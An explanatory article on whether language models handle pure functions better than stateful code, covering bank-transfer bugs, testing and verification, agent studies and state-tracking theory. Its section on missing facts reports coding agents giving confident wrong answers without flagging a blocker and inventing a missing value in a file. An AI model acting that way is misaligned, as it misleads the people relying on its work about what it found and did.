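# Pure functions, stateful code and language models: what models handle well and what can be checked

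## What are pure functions and stateful code, and what does checking a program involve?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write and edit computer programs. Programmers who work with them often report that the models are reliable on small, self-contained pieces of code that compute an answer from their inputs, and less reliable where many parts of a program read and overwrite the same stored data. Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, an essay in favour of a language built around unchanging values, gives the usual explanation. It argues that where data can change, any call may alter any object in the system, so reading a few lines on their own reveals very little about what the code does, "for both humans and agents". We need some terms to state this belief precisely enough to test it, and most of them are much older than language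 models.

A *function* is a named piece of code that takes inputs and usually returns a result. A *side effect* is anything code does besides returning a result, such as changing a variable, writing a file or accessing a network. Kuchling's *Functional Programming HOWTO*, a guide in Python's official documentation, gives printing to the screen and pausing for a second as examples, since programmers use those commands only for their side effects. A *pure function* has no side effects, and its result depends only on its inputs.

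*Mutable state* means stored values that a program can change while it runs, and *imperative code* is code written as a sequence of commands that change state. A textbook chapter on Source Academy, a site for teaching programming, compares a pure and a stateful way to subtract withdrawals from a balance of 25. The pure function returns 5 every time it is called with a withdrawal of 20. The stateful version stores the new balance after each call, so the first withdrawal of 20 returns 5 and the second returns −15. The two calls are identical, so a reader has to know what ran earlier to predict the second result.

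State is harder to follow under *aliasing*, when two names refer to the same stored object and a change made through one is visible through the other. In the textbook's example, Peter and Paul share a bank account, and the program has a separate name for each man's access to it. To find every line that could change Paul's balance, a programmer must also check lines that mention only Peter.

### A bank transfer, written twice

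This Python code transfers money between two accounts. The balances are whole dollars, and to keep the example short, the code does not check that the source account holds enough money.

```python
def transfer(accounts, source, dest, amount):
    source_balance = accounts[source]
    dest_balance = accounts[dest]
    accounts[source] = source_balance - amount
    accounts[dest] = dest_balance + amount
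```

The function reads both balances and then writes both. Moving 30 from an account holding 100 to one holding 50 correctly leaves 70 and 80. But if the source and destination are the same account, holding 100, the first two lines of the body each read 100. The third writes 70. The fourth adds 30 to the 100 read earlier and replaces the 70 with 130. The account has gained 30, though its balance should not have changed.

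The bug depends on both aliasing (`source` and `dest` are now two names for one stored number) and the order of the commands. Swapping the middle two lines of the body removes the bug, because the program then reads 100, writes 70, reads 70 and writes 100.

In *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework*, Milo, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) trace a theft in September 2020 to this bug, with the same four lines in the same order. An attacker took about $8 million from bZx, a lending platform that ran on a blockchain, by transferring tokens from an account to itself. The attacker returned the funds a few days later, after getting caught, according to The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*.

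The pure version is shorter:

```python
def transfer_pure(source_balance, dest_balance, amount):
    return source_balance - amount, dest_balance + amount
```

The function takes two balances, returns two balances and stores nothing. The returned balances always have the same sum as the original ones, because (a − x) + (b + x) = a + b for any numbers.

Other code still has to fetch the balances and store the results, and the same mistake can recur there. If a caller fetches 100 twice from a single account, the pure function returns 70 and 130. If the caller then writes both numbers to that account, the balance ends at 130 again, so the program is still wrong even though the function preserved the total of 200.

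### Functional languages, functional style and pure functions

A *functional language*, such as Haskell, OCaml or Elixir, is built around functions and unchanging values. These languages differ a good deal in how strict they are. *Mutability and Imperative Control Flow*, a tutorial on OCaml's own site, teaches mutable variables and loops, and a programmer could write the faulty transfer in OCaml almost line for line. Using a functional language therefore doesn't guarantee pure functions, though discussions of the topic often treat the two as one thing.

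Programmers can use a functional style even in languages that are not usually considered functional. Loyola University Chicago's textbook chapter *Functional Programming* describes the style as computing results with pure functions over immutable values, and lists Python among the languages that support both functional and imperative styles. Kuchling adds that Python programmers who use the functional style usually write functions that look pure from outside but assign to local variables inside.

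Purity itself belongs to a single function, whatever the language. Bright (2008), in *Purity*, sets out how D, an imperative language, lets a programmer mark one function as pure and has the compiler check the claim. His two examples both add up a list of numbers in a loop. The pure one keeps its running total in a local variable that vanishes when the function returns. The impure one keeps the total in a variable that survives from one call to the next, so the same list gives a different answer the second time. (D's rule is looser than the definition used here, since it also accepts inputs that refer to mutable data.)

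Some functions are hard to classify as pure or impure because their behavior depends on what the caller supplies. *Functional Programming Lessons in Imperative Code*, a series of essays by a programmer who works mostly in the language Go, gives the example of a function that returns the last ten characters of a web page. The caller supplies a "fetcher" that the function uses to get the page. The function is extremely impure if the fetcher contacts the internet, but behaves purely if the fetcher looks the page up in a fixed table.

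These distinctions affect how to interpret the evidence on language models. Haskell and Python also differ in syntax, libraries and the amount of code available for training, so an experiment that compares them is weak evidence about purity unless the experimenter holds those things fixed. A pure function can also contain a loop that updates a variable, and a person or model reading the body must still follow that variable as it changes.

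### How a model produces code, and what pass@1 counts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Software first converts the request into *tokens*, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model takes in these tokens and produces new ones incrementally, and the software turns the new tokens back into text. Nothing in this process runs the code, so if the model writes the faulty transfer, no account changes and no error message appears.

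A *coding agent* runs the model in a loop and lets it request tools, for instance to open a file, edit it or run the tests. The agent carries out each request, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message for the user and no further request. Each query and its reply have to fit into the *context window*, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that the model can handle at once. Hundreds of tool calls can fill it, so an agent working in a large program may have to condense the earlier text.

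Most of the figures on how well models write code are *pass@1* scores: the share of tasks on which a model's first answer passes all the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set the pattern with HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. To reduce the effect of luck they drew many answers per problem. If n answers include c that pass, the chance that at least one of k answers picked at random passes is

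pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They then averaged this over the problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a problem on which 50 of 200 answers pass contributes 0.25.

A program can pass all its tests and still be incorrect. The stateful transfer would pass any set of tests that only transferred money between different accounts, and would count as a success. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to the HumanEval problems, which cut the pass@1 of the models then available by up to 19.3%. HumanEval's tasks are also standalone functions, and the sample problems that Chen and colleagues print (add one to every number in a list, sum certain elements of a list) all ask for a result computed from the inputs. A high HumanEval score is therefore mostly evidence about how well a model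 writes small pure functions, not how well it would handle shared accounts.

### Five ways to check a program

The order below runs from the check that establishes least to the one that can establish most.

The first way to check a program is for a person or a model to read the code and judge whether it looks right. Reading can in principle catch any error, but there is no guarantee that it will. *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing* (Milo, 2020) reports that two security companies spent 19 person-weeks auditing the bZx code, and they still missed the error in the four lines.

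An *example test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the tester expects. The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the output is right. Here it is a pair of expected balances, 70 and 80, for a transfer of 30 between accounts holding 100 and 50. A passing test establishes that the program works on that input. Testing a transfer from an account to itself would expose the bug, but Milo and colleagues point out that somebody must already suspect that this case might go wrong in order to write the test.

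With a *property-based test*, the tester relies less on suspecting which inputs will fail. The tester states a general rule, such as "a transfer leaves the sum of all balances unchanged", and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. Milo and colleagues tested this rule on a copy of the bZx code, using a tool that tries 10,000 inputs by default, and it found a self-transfer as a minimal counterexample. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had language models write such tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. The programs' maintainers have confirmed 65 of the bugs the researchers reported.

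The result is still only as good as the inputs and the rule. If a generator picks the source and destination at random from three accounts, one transfer in three is a self-transfer. If it picks from a million accounts, 10,000 transfers have about a 1% chance of including even one. A transfer function that did nothing would also satisfy the rule.

*Type checking* is harder to place in this ranking. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and a type checker confirms before the program runs that each operation receives the kind it needs. OCaml's tutorial shows the compiler rejecting a line that supplies a command where a number is required. Unlike testing, type checking covers every input, but it guarantees only what the types express. Ordinary types would catch a call that gave an account's name as the amount, but they would miss the faulty transfer because 130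 and 100 are both whole numbers.

*Formal verification* means proving that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof can cover every input and any rule that someone can state exactly. In the classic method, as Kuchling describes it in his guide, a person writes down what is true before each line, shows what is therefore true after it, and continues until the last line yields the required result. He calls this largely impractical for Python software, partly because the proof might itself contain a mistake. To catch such mistakes, people now have software check the proof. This is often a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq, which checks each step of a proof that a person or model writes in it.

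The line of algebra given earlier proves that the pure transfer preserves the sum. The same rule is false for the stateful transfer, and an attempt to prove it would fail at the case where both names refer to the same account. If the specification assumed that the accounts were different, the proof would succeed, but a caller who passed the same account twice would still trigger the bug.

Milo and colleagues describe a real failure of this general kind. Dexter, an exchange for digital tokens, was formally verified against a specification that covered single calls but not sequences of calls. In an early version, a trader who sold 14 tokens and then 16 received 5 coins for each sale, 10 in total, while selling all 30 at once would have brought only 9. The developers fixed the fault before release.

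### Four claims in one

The belief that language models are good at pure code and bad at stateful code combines at least four claims:

1. Models read pure code better, in the sense that they more often work out correctly what it does.
2. Models write pure code better.
3. Models do worse in large stateful systems, and the state is the reason.
4. Pure code is easier to check, whoever wrote it.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A model might follow a Haskell function without error and still write poor Haskell because it was trained on less of it. It might track every assignment in a forty-line function but fail in a program of a thousand files because the relevant line was outside its context window. That failure would be due to the program's size rather than its state. The fourth claim is more about code than about models. Pure functions could be easier to test and prove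 correct even if models made more mistakes in writing them, and a team choosing between the two styles would then have to weigh the extra mistakes against the better chance of catching them.

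## Why would hidden state make code harder for a language model?

A model's information about a program comes from the text in its context window and what it retained from training. Training covers popular public libraries but usually not a company's private code. So if the meaning of a line depends on code outside the window, a coding agent has to find that code, or the model has to guess. *Local reasoning* means working out what a piece of code does without reading the rest of the program. The argument against mutable state is that it makes local reasoning unsafe.

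José Valim, who created Elixir, illustrates this in Dashbit's essay of February 2026 with a project and its manager. Here is his example in Python, with a third line added:

```python
manager = project.get_manager()
project.update_version()
print(manager.role)
```

Suppose the manager's role is "lead" when the first line runs. A model that sees only these lines would naturally predict that the program prints "lead". But `update_version` might look like this:

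```python
def update_version(self):
    self.version += 1
    self.manager.role = "adviser"
```

If `get_manager` returns the project's own manager object, `manager` and `self.manager` are aliases, and the program prints "adviser". If it returns a copy, the program prints "lead". A reader therefore needs the bodies of both functions, and of any functions they call, to predict the output of three lines.

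The Elixir version of the first two lines is:

```elixir
manager = Project.get_manager(project)
project = Project.update_version(project)
```

Values in Elixir never change, so `manager` still holds the same value after the second line, whatever `update_version` does. The function can only return a new project, which the second line stores under the old name. To update a separate manager as well, the function would have to take both the project and the manager as inputs and return both, so the change would be visible in the call.

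This guarantee only rules out changes to a value that the caller already holds. `update_version` could still return a project that contains a demoted manager, and the value fetched earlier would then be out of date. The function could also write to a database, since Elixir doesn't forbid side effects. A reader who wants to know if `manager` is still current has to open the function, just as in Python.

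### The case from practice

Valim has an interest in recommending Elixir, and he offers little evidence on this point. He starts from a benchmark that tests single answers, on which Elixir scored highest, and admits that he has no comparable data for coding agents. In the InfoQ podcast episode *Do Functional Programming and Agents Play Well Together towards Improved Code Quality*, Uberto Barbini also argues that immutable data and pure functions help agents produce better code.

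A programmer who mainly uses Codex gives a more detailed account on the blog debugndiscover. The example is a billing object that computes price quotes and stores a default region, the tax rates it has looked up and the last customer's ID. In a variant of the blog's task, an agent must add a reduced tax rate for charities. Suppose it applies the reduction just before the line that saves the region's rate. If the program keeps one billing object for everybody, the next ordinary customer in that region will pay the charity rate. Nothing goes wrong if the program creates a new object for each request, even though the edited method is identical.

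The blogger's alternative uses functions that take the order and the tax policy as inputs. With this style, Codex reportedly wanders less and makes fewer wrong guesses about structure. The blogger calls this a working hypothesis from repeated use, not the result of a controlled study. Other developers see less of a contrast. One developer in the Scala forum thread *Type signatures as the human-AI contract* has a model write purity-first Scala but reports a substantial boost in Rust, Java and looser Scala too.

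PragDave's *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too* describes an informal experiment by Dave Thomas. He asked Claude which style rules would suit code it had to work on. Over two days, Claude wrote the same code in different ways and gave the versions to separate agents with the same task. Claude and Thomas then graded the results. The rules they arrived at were long names, no more than five local variables in a scope, functions of about four lines, modules of about 700 lines, less coupling (dependence between parts) and good comments. None of them concerns mutable data. But Thomas was working on rules for Elixir, where data is immutable, so the question may never have come up.

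### What agents do when a fact is missing

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested the guessing part of the argument directly in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They built programs with eight groups of three files, where each group depended on an arbitrary value stored in one file. Four tests, which the agents could not see, relied on each value. With all eight values present, the agents passed all 32 tests. As the researchers removed the values two at a time, the median run passed 24, 16, 8 and finally 0 tests, failing exactly those that relied on a missing value.

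Whether an agent reported the problem depended mostly on the model. When every value was gone, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight runs, and Claude Sonnet did so in two of eight. GPT-5, running in Codex, never reported this and gave a confident wrong answer each time. Claude Haiku wrote the missing file itself in three of eight runs, with an invented value.

So models do guess when they lack a fact, and some do it silently. But the missing values were constants, not mutable state. The researchers had also deleted them, whereas an agent working on Valim's example could open `update_version`. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from public Python projects, Mohammadi and colleagues found that reading the files connected to an edit predicted success no better than chance. They suggest models may already know those projects from training.

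A team could leave its code alone and write the hidden facts in an instruction file for agents. Many projects now keep such a file, but *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files raised costs without meaningfully affecting performance. They can also go out of date, and agents may follow them anyway. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that required a worse practice than the one used in the surrounding code, and the agents followed the standard in every decision. With no standard, they chose the better practice 33% of the time. A function's list of inputs is harder to neglect, because a call that ignores it will usually fail.

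### What happens when the facts are scattered

An agent can have access to every fact and still combine them badly. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) tested whether agents could read real Python libraries and work out the value that a test should expect. Over 2,492 questions, accuracy ranged from 51% for Qwen3-Coder-480B to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also measured how much code was relevant to each answer, how many steps the program took to reach it, and how many independent inputs determined it.

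The number of inputs was the measure most closely linked to failure, and the other two were no longer significant once the analysis included all three. These links are weak, however. The correlation between the number of inputs and accuracy was between −0.16 and −0.23 depending on the model, which accounts for at most about 5% of the variation. In one case, an agent built the right graph and found the right paths through it but did not follow an instruction to stop at two steps.

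Li and colleagues also found that four of the five models did better on cachetools, a library of caches whose contents change as a program uses them, than on toolz, a library of functional tools. Kimi-K2 scored 79% on cachetools and 63% on toolz. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with 80% on cachetools and 83% on toolz. The toolz questions may just have been harder, so this isn't evidence that state helps, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that state is the main obstacle to reading code.

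Newer models also do worse as the relevant material grows. *WitnessGym* (2026) asked agents to write tests that expose a bug. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when the bug had a short execution context (roughly, the code that runs on the way to it) and in 52% when the context was long. With longer contexts, agents had to reconstruct more intermediate states, setup choices and dependencies, so state is one of several possible explanations for the drop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test of nine models on long code, in which performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens. The models were weakest at understanding how units of code relate to each other.

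Whether length alone does harm is less clear. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded problems with irrelevant text or blank spaces in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On HumanEval, GPT-4o lost 3.1 percentage points with 30,000 tokens of blank space and nothing with half as much. Both models are now old. Mohammadi and colleagues moved a needed fact up to 128,000 characters away from the edit and saw no loss, but their agents succeeded almost every time, so they could have missed a small effect. For recent agents, the amount of relevant text probably matters more than the total amount.

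Changes that touch many places are also hard for language models. *Update from Hell* (2026) classified 1,262 failed attempts to adapt programs to new versions of the libraries they use. The most common fault, found in 36.5% of them, was an incomplete migration, in which the agent fixed some of the affected code and missed the rest. In *CrossSWE* (2026), where each task needs coordinated changes to several repositories, the most common failure was inconsistency between them. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), agents translated whole programs and averaged 15.3% on those above 50,000 lines, even though they could open any file on demand.

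These results partly support Valim's argument and partly weaken it. In the Python version, `update_version` can start demoting managers without any edit to the code that calls it. In Elixir, if the manager is a separate value, every caller has to pass it in and store the new one, so an agent has more places to miss. But the compiler tends to catch a missed place. Dashbit notes that Elixir's compiler looks for calls to undefined functions, which would include a call with the old number of inputs. The Python caller would keep running with a manager whose role had changed.

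### How much of this is about functional programming?

Both examples above use ordinary objects with stored fields, which are common in Python and Java, and neither contains a global variable. One could still object that they are just bad code. A careful programmer could have avoided the trouble in either language by returning a copy of the manager or passing in the tax rate, and debugndiscover recommends the functional style without recommending a functional language. But in Python an agent has to open a function to find out whether its author was careful, which is unnecessary in Elixir.

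Small modules and clear dependencies might bring much of the benefit without any ban on changing data. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in tidiness. The messier versions had more tangled functions, duplicated logic or dead code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks, ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so tidiness made no real difference to success. It did make the work cheaper: the agent used 7% fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The savings came mostly from tasks that spanned several modules. Where the work centred on one complicated spot, splitting the code into small helpers saved no tokens, because the agent had to open more files. (Both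 researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool that measured tidiness.)

Weaker models seem to depend more on good structure. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to tidy up short Python programs without changing their behaviour. Qwen3-Coder-30B succeeded with 81% of the programs that a commercial quality score rated healthy and 72% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with 87% and 84%, a gap that could be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the score. The score measures things like deep nesting, and Borg and colleagues list the extent of a program's side effects among the factors still to study. Neither experiment isolates the effect of state, and both suggest that stronger models tolerate untidy code fairly well.

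Most advice of this kind was first meant for people. Claude's rules reminded Thomas of what a teacher would tell a programming class in its first week. He suggests, as an untested theory, that this is because people and models both have limited attention. This weakens the idea that models have a special problem with state, though it is no reason to reject the advice. Showing a special problem would require comparing how much worse models and human programmers each do when code becomes stateful. Neither Trivedi and Schmitt nor Borg and colleagues had people attempt the same tasks as the models.

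Functional code can hide context as well. Haskell has *type classes*, which let one name stand for different functions depending on the types involved. The operator `<>` joins two lists, but on other types it adds two numbers or keeps the larger one, and a line in another file may determine the type. Some functional code is also *lazy*, meaning it computes or does something only when another part of the program requires it. OOFP's *Referential Transparency in TypeScript*, an essay in favour of functional style, has a `register` function that only returns a description of the registration work, and nobody is registered until other code runs it.

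The essay draws on an audit of a TypeScript system with about 1,500 source files. The audit also found nested chains of functions that hid the order of events, and some parsers that read the clock, so the same input could produce different results. Li and colleagues offer a little evidence that hidden code can be as troublesome as hidden state. The Python library attrs generates code that never appears in the program's text. Kimi-K2 answered 43% of the questions about attrs correctly, compared with 79% for cachetools, but there were only 58 questions.

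Training may also bias models against functional code. Kent Beck, a well-known writer on programming, reports in *Functional Genie* that getting functional Rust out of a model takes deliberate prompting, because the model otherwise falls back on imperative patterns. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, even when they were writing Haskell, OCaml and Scala. An agent that extends a functional program may therefore add state that the program's author kept out.

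## Can language models follow values that change as a program runs?

If models read pure code better than stateful code, a likely reason is that they struggle with *state tracking*, which means working out the current value of something after a series of changes. Researchers often study it with a shell game. Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and somebody swaps two of them at a time:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
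|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| places 1 and 5 | E C A D B |

Each swap is easy on its own, but to know what the third one does to the row, you have to know where the first two left the cups. The order of the swaps also matters. Doing the second before the first would end with E A B D C. Language models have the same difficulty, according to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026). They usually read a single event correctly but have trouble combining it with everything that came before.

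Some values are much easier to track. *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for comparing model designs, includes a running total that keeps only the last digit, so inputs of 2, 7 and 5 give 2, 9 and 4. Addition gives the same result in any order, so a model can add all the numbers at once instead of one by one.

### How much can a model track without writing anything down?

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the input tokens at once. The number of sequential steps it can do before producing its next token is therefore the same for ten swaps as for ten thousand.

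Complexity theory makes this limit precise by sorting problems according to the circuits that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the number of gates a signal passes through between input and output. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, and some gates can output the majority value of many inputs. In NC1, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has at most two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

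*Learning to Read Events* cites two relevant results. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if NC1 contains any problem outside TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can track the five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements. The argument doesn't apply to four cups, because shortcuts of fixed depth exist.

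The main limit is the number of rounds of work, not memory. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, and *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) points out that 7 bits are enough to record the current one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compares two problems with 60 possible states each. The first is counting modulo 60, which a shallow circuit can do perfectly. The second is tracking five items through the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce. If the steps are random, no shallow circuit does better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. But if nearly all the steps leave the items where they are, a shallow circuit gets almost every case right. Real programs are probably closer to this easy case, since most lines don't change any given variable.

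All of this assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. Hardly anyone expects them to turn out equal, but the conjecture that they differ appears to still be open, even though AI systems have recently proved several old conjectures in complexity theory. *Learning to Read Events*, from November 2026, calls it the standard conjecture. None of the 40 theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has a title that mentions separating the two classes. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that November's proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

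The limit is also less strict in practice than it sounds. A reader can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 128 swaps to a single rearrangement in seven rounds. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives the matching requirement that the number of layers grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the length of the game therefore needs only a constant number of extra layers, and the theory does not rule out a large model that handles 128 swaps. However, a model may not learn this method. *Learning to Read Events* notes that models tend to learn shortcuts that work at the lengths used in training but fail at longer ones.

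### Why does writing out the steps help?

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next token. Suppose it writes "B A C D E" after the first swap. To apply the second swap, it needs only that line and the swap, so the work per swap stays small and constant however long the game has lasted. The number of rounds of computation now grows with the length of the answer, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits the length of the game. It is enough for the model to write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

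*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) concludes that a model can compute a running total without writing anything down, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, it has to write down the state to follow the cups through a long enough sequence. Models that reason at length before they answer can write down the state as they go.

Written steps bring a different problem. One mistake spoils everything after it, so in a long program each step must be extremely reliable. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 128 steps without an error only 28% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 88%.

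### Can training make the steps reliable?

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, tested how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of training on program runs. Most code in training data has no record of what happened when it ran. The researchers ran about 300,000 Python functions on generated inputs and recorded a *trace* of each run, which lists the program's state as it executes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on these traces.

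One test gave the model some code and the current state and asked for the state after the next line:

| What the model had to get right | Prompted only | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|
| Which line comes next | 53.8% | 99.5% |
| Values of the variables | 26.9% | 97.7% |
| The whole state | 10.6% | 96.3% |

Without the training, the model usually failed to follow even one line. The answer format was new to the untrained model, which may explain some of the gap. But the test shows that a model can write plausible Python and still be poor at predicting what a line of it does.

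Another test, CruxEval, has models predict the output of short Python functions. The original model scored 37.8%. Training it to give outputs without writing any steps raised this to 49.3%, while training it to write out the variables that changed at each step raised it to 79.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the written steps, as the theory would suggest. GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, scored 82% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so special training is not the only way to reach a score this high.

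Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also varied how much of the program's run the model could see. In one version it added each new state to a growing history, and in another it saw only the current state and replaced it at each step. The second version did far better on long runs. On a program that simulates a four-bit counter, it once made 14,055 correct predictions in a row, but it failed on one of the nine inputs, which was not the largest.

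Training a model to follow programs did very little to help it write them. When the researchers added traces to the training for code generation, the best version raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 56.7% to 58.5%, and another lowered it to 53.7%.

### Where do long runs go wrong?

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) turned the cup game into Python. Each program gives values to five variables, then shuffles those values 8 to 128 times with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The main model tested was CWM, which Meta trained on Python traces. At each step, CWM writes the command that runs next, then the values of all the variables.

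CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer, and collapsed beyond 64 steps. Rahmani found that its first mistake was usually in the command rather than in tracking the state. CWM would write a shuffle that was not the next one in the program, and then apply it. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, so that CWM only had to update the values, it got the final state right in 90% of the 128-step programs. That is about one wrong update in 1,200, assuming its errors were independent and never cancelled out.

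So the model could keep track of the values but lost its place in the program. That is especially easy to do in a long column of nearly identical lines, and the lines of ordinary code would be easier to tell apart. GPT-5 also got worse as the programs grew, but Rahmani required it to reply with only the final values, so its scores are weak evidence about what it could do if it wrote out every step.

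Results on more varied programs also suggest that the number of changes is not the main difficulty. In Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, models had to predict the final values of all the variables in programs written in a small C-like language. People wrote one set of programs, a model translated a second set from C++, and a random generator produced the third. The first two columns of figures are medians, and the others are the share of programs each model got right:

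| Programs | Lines of code | Assignments executed | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | 9 | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 62 | 94% | 91% | 82% |
| Randomly generated | 794 | 86 | 57% | 73% | 16% |

Between the first two sets, the number of executed assignments rises almost sevenfold and accuracy falls only a little. Between the last two, the number of assignments rises by about 40%, and GPT-5-mini's error rate rises from 6% to 43%. The programs in the last set are also more than seven times longer than those in the set before, and their conditions and loops are nested far more deeply.

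Thimmaiah and colleagues name state tracking as a bottleneck. Their statistical analysis linked errors on the two harder sets to program size and to data flow, meaning the way values pass from one line to another. One measure of data flow, which counts how often the code uses and redefines its variables, rises from a median of 48 in the translated programs to about 6,000 in the generated ones. This somewhat supports the case against mutable state. If a program never reassigns a variable, each use of that variable has one definition to look up, whereas in the generated programs it may have dozens. But size and nesting also rose, and may explain some of the errors, and the randomly generated programs don't resemble code that people write.

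### What if familiar symbols change their meaning?

A model may reach the correct final state by recognising a familiar pattern rather than following the program. To test for this, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models a formal set of rules for the programming language and then changed the rules. One version swapped the meanings of common operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `-` meant addition. Another replaced the usual symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models rarely encounter.

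On human-written programs, o3-mini got 100% right under the normal rules, 84% with the unfamiliar letters and 41% with the exchanged operators. GPT-5-mini scored 99%, 94% and 79%. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason step by step, fell from 75% to 56% and then to 3%. Most models found the exchanged operators harder than the letters, which had no prior meaning, so the models' errors came mainly from still reading `+` as plus. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores barely dropped, at 100%, 94% and 97%, which shows that the weakness is not inherent to language models. On randomly generated programs, however, exchanging the operators cut even Gemini's score from 69% to 26%.

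The researchers also asked models for a complete record of each run, including every rule applied and every intermediate state. Gemini had the best score under the normal rules, 32%, though it almost always got the final values of the same programs right. This is a strict test, because a single error made the whole record wrong. Even so, models may often reach the right values without carrying out each step.

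One task asked models to list the rules that applied in programs where no variable changed until the last step. Swapping operators still caused errors, with o3-mini's score falling from 93% to 65% and GPT-5-mini's from 92% to 83%. Relying on operators' usual meanings is therefore a problem even when there is no changing state to follow. This could particularly affect functional code, because libraries in languages such as Haskell often define their own operators. But listing rules is a different task from predicting values, so comparing the two sets of scores does not show how much harder mutation makes a program.

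### What if the reader can't see the change?

In the cup game, the player sees every swap, but someone reading a real program often can't tell which changes have happened. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a line that swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. After that line, the reader knows only that each order has a 50% chance. If the program later prints the first variable and it still has its original value, the reader can rule out the swap. Until then, the reader has to keep track of both possibilities, and more lines like this can multiply them.

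Besides randomness, they list calls to outside services and hidden state in the program's environment as sources of such branches. In Valim's example, the manager's role after the call is similarly uncertain for a model that has not opened `update_version`.

Siems and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small transformer, on Python sessions of 64 commands that shuffled five variables, and varied how often print statements revealed the values. Accuracy fell quickly as the print statements became less frequent. When each command moved all five variables, the model learned the task only if the state was printed after every command.

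They then compared a transformer with 280 million parameters with *recurrent networks* of the same size. A recurrent network carries a memory forward from token to token, so it does more sequential work on a longer input. A version of one recurrent design, DeltaNet, learned to track the variables perfectly, even on sessions longer than any in its training. The transformer never learned the task. This agrees with the theory, but these models are tiny compared with large assistants, which can also write out the intermediate steps. Siems and colleagues also show that the DeltaNet design can do worse than older kinds of recurrent network when the program contains branches hidden from the model.

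### Would pure code remove the difficulty?

Purity removes the hidden branches, because a pure function cannot call a random number generator or an outside service. But Siems and colleagues name two more sources of uncertainty that arise just as easily with pure functions. A model may estimate the result of a computationally intensive loop or recursion instead of working through it, or it may have to work backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it.

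Nor does purity remove the need to go through the steps in order. Here is the cup game as a loop and as a pure recursive function, which is a function that calls itself:

```python
def shuffle(cups, swaps):
    for i, j in swaps:
        cups[i], cups[j] = cups[j], cups[i]
    return cups

def shuffle_pure(cups, swaps):
    if not swaps:
        return cups
    i, j = swaps[0]
    return shuffle_pure(swapped(cups, i, j), swaps[1:])
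```

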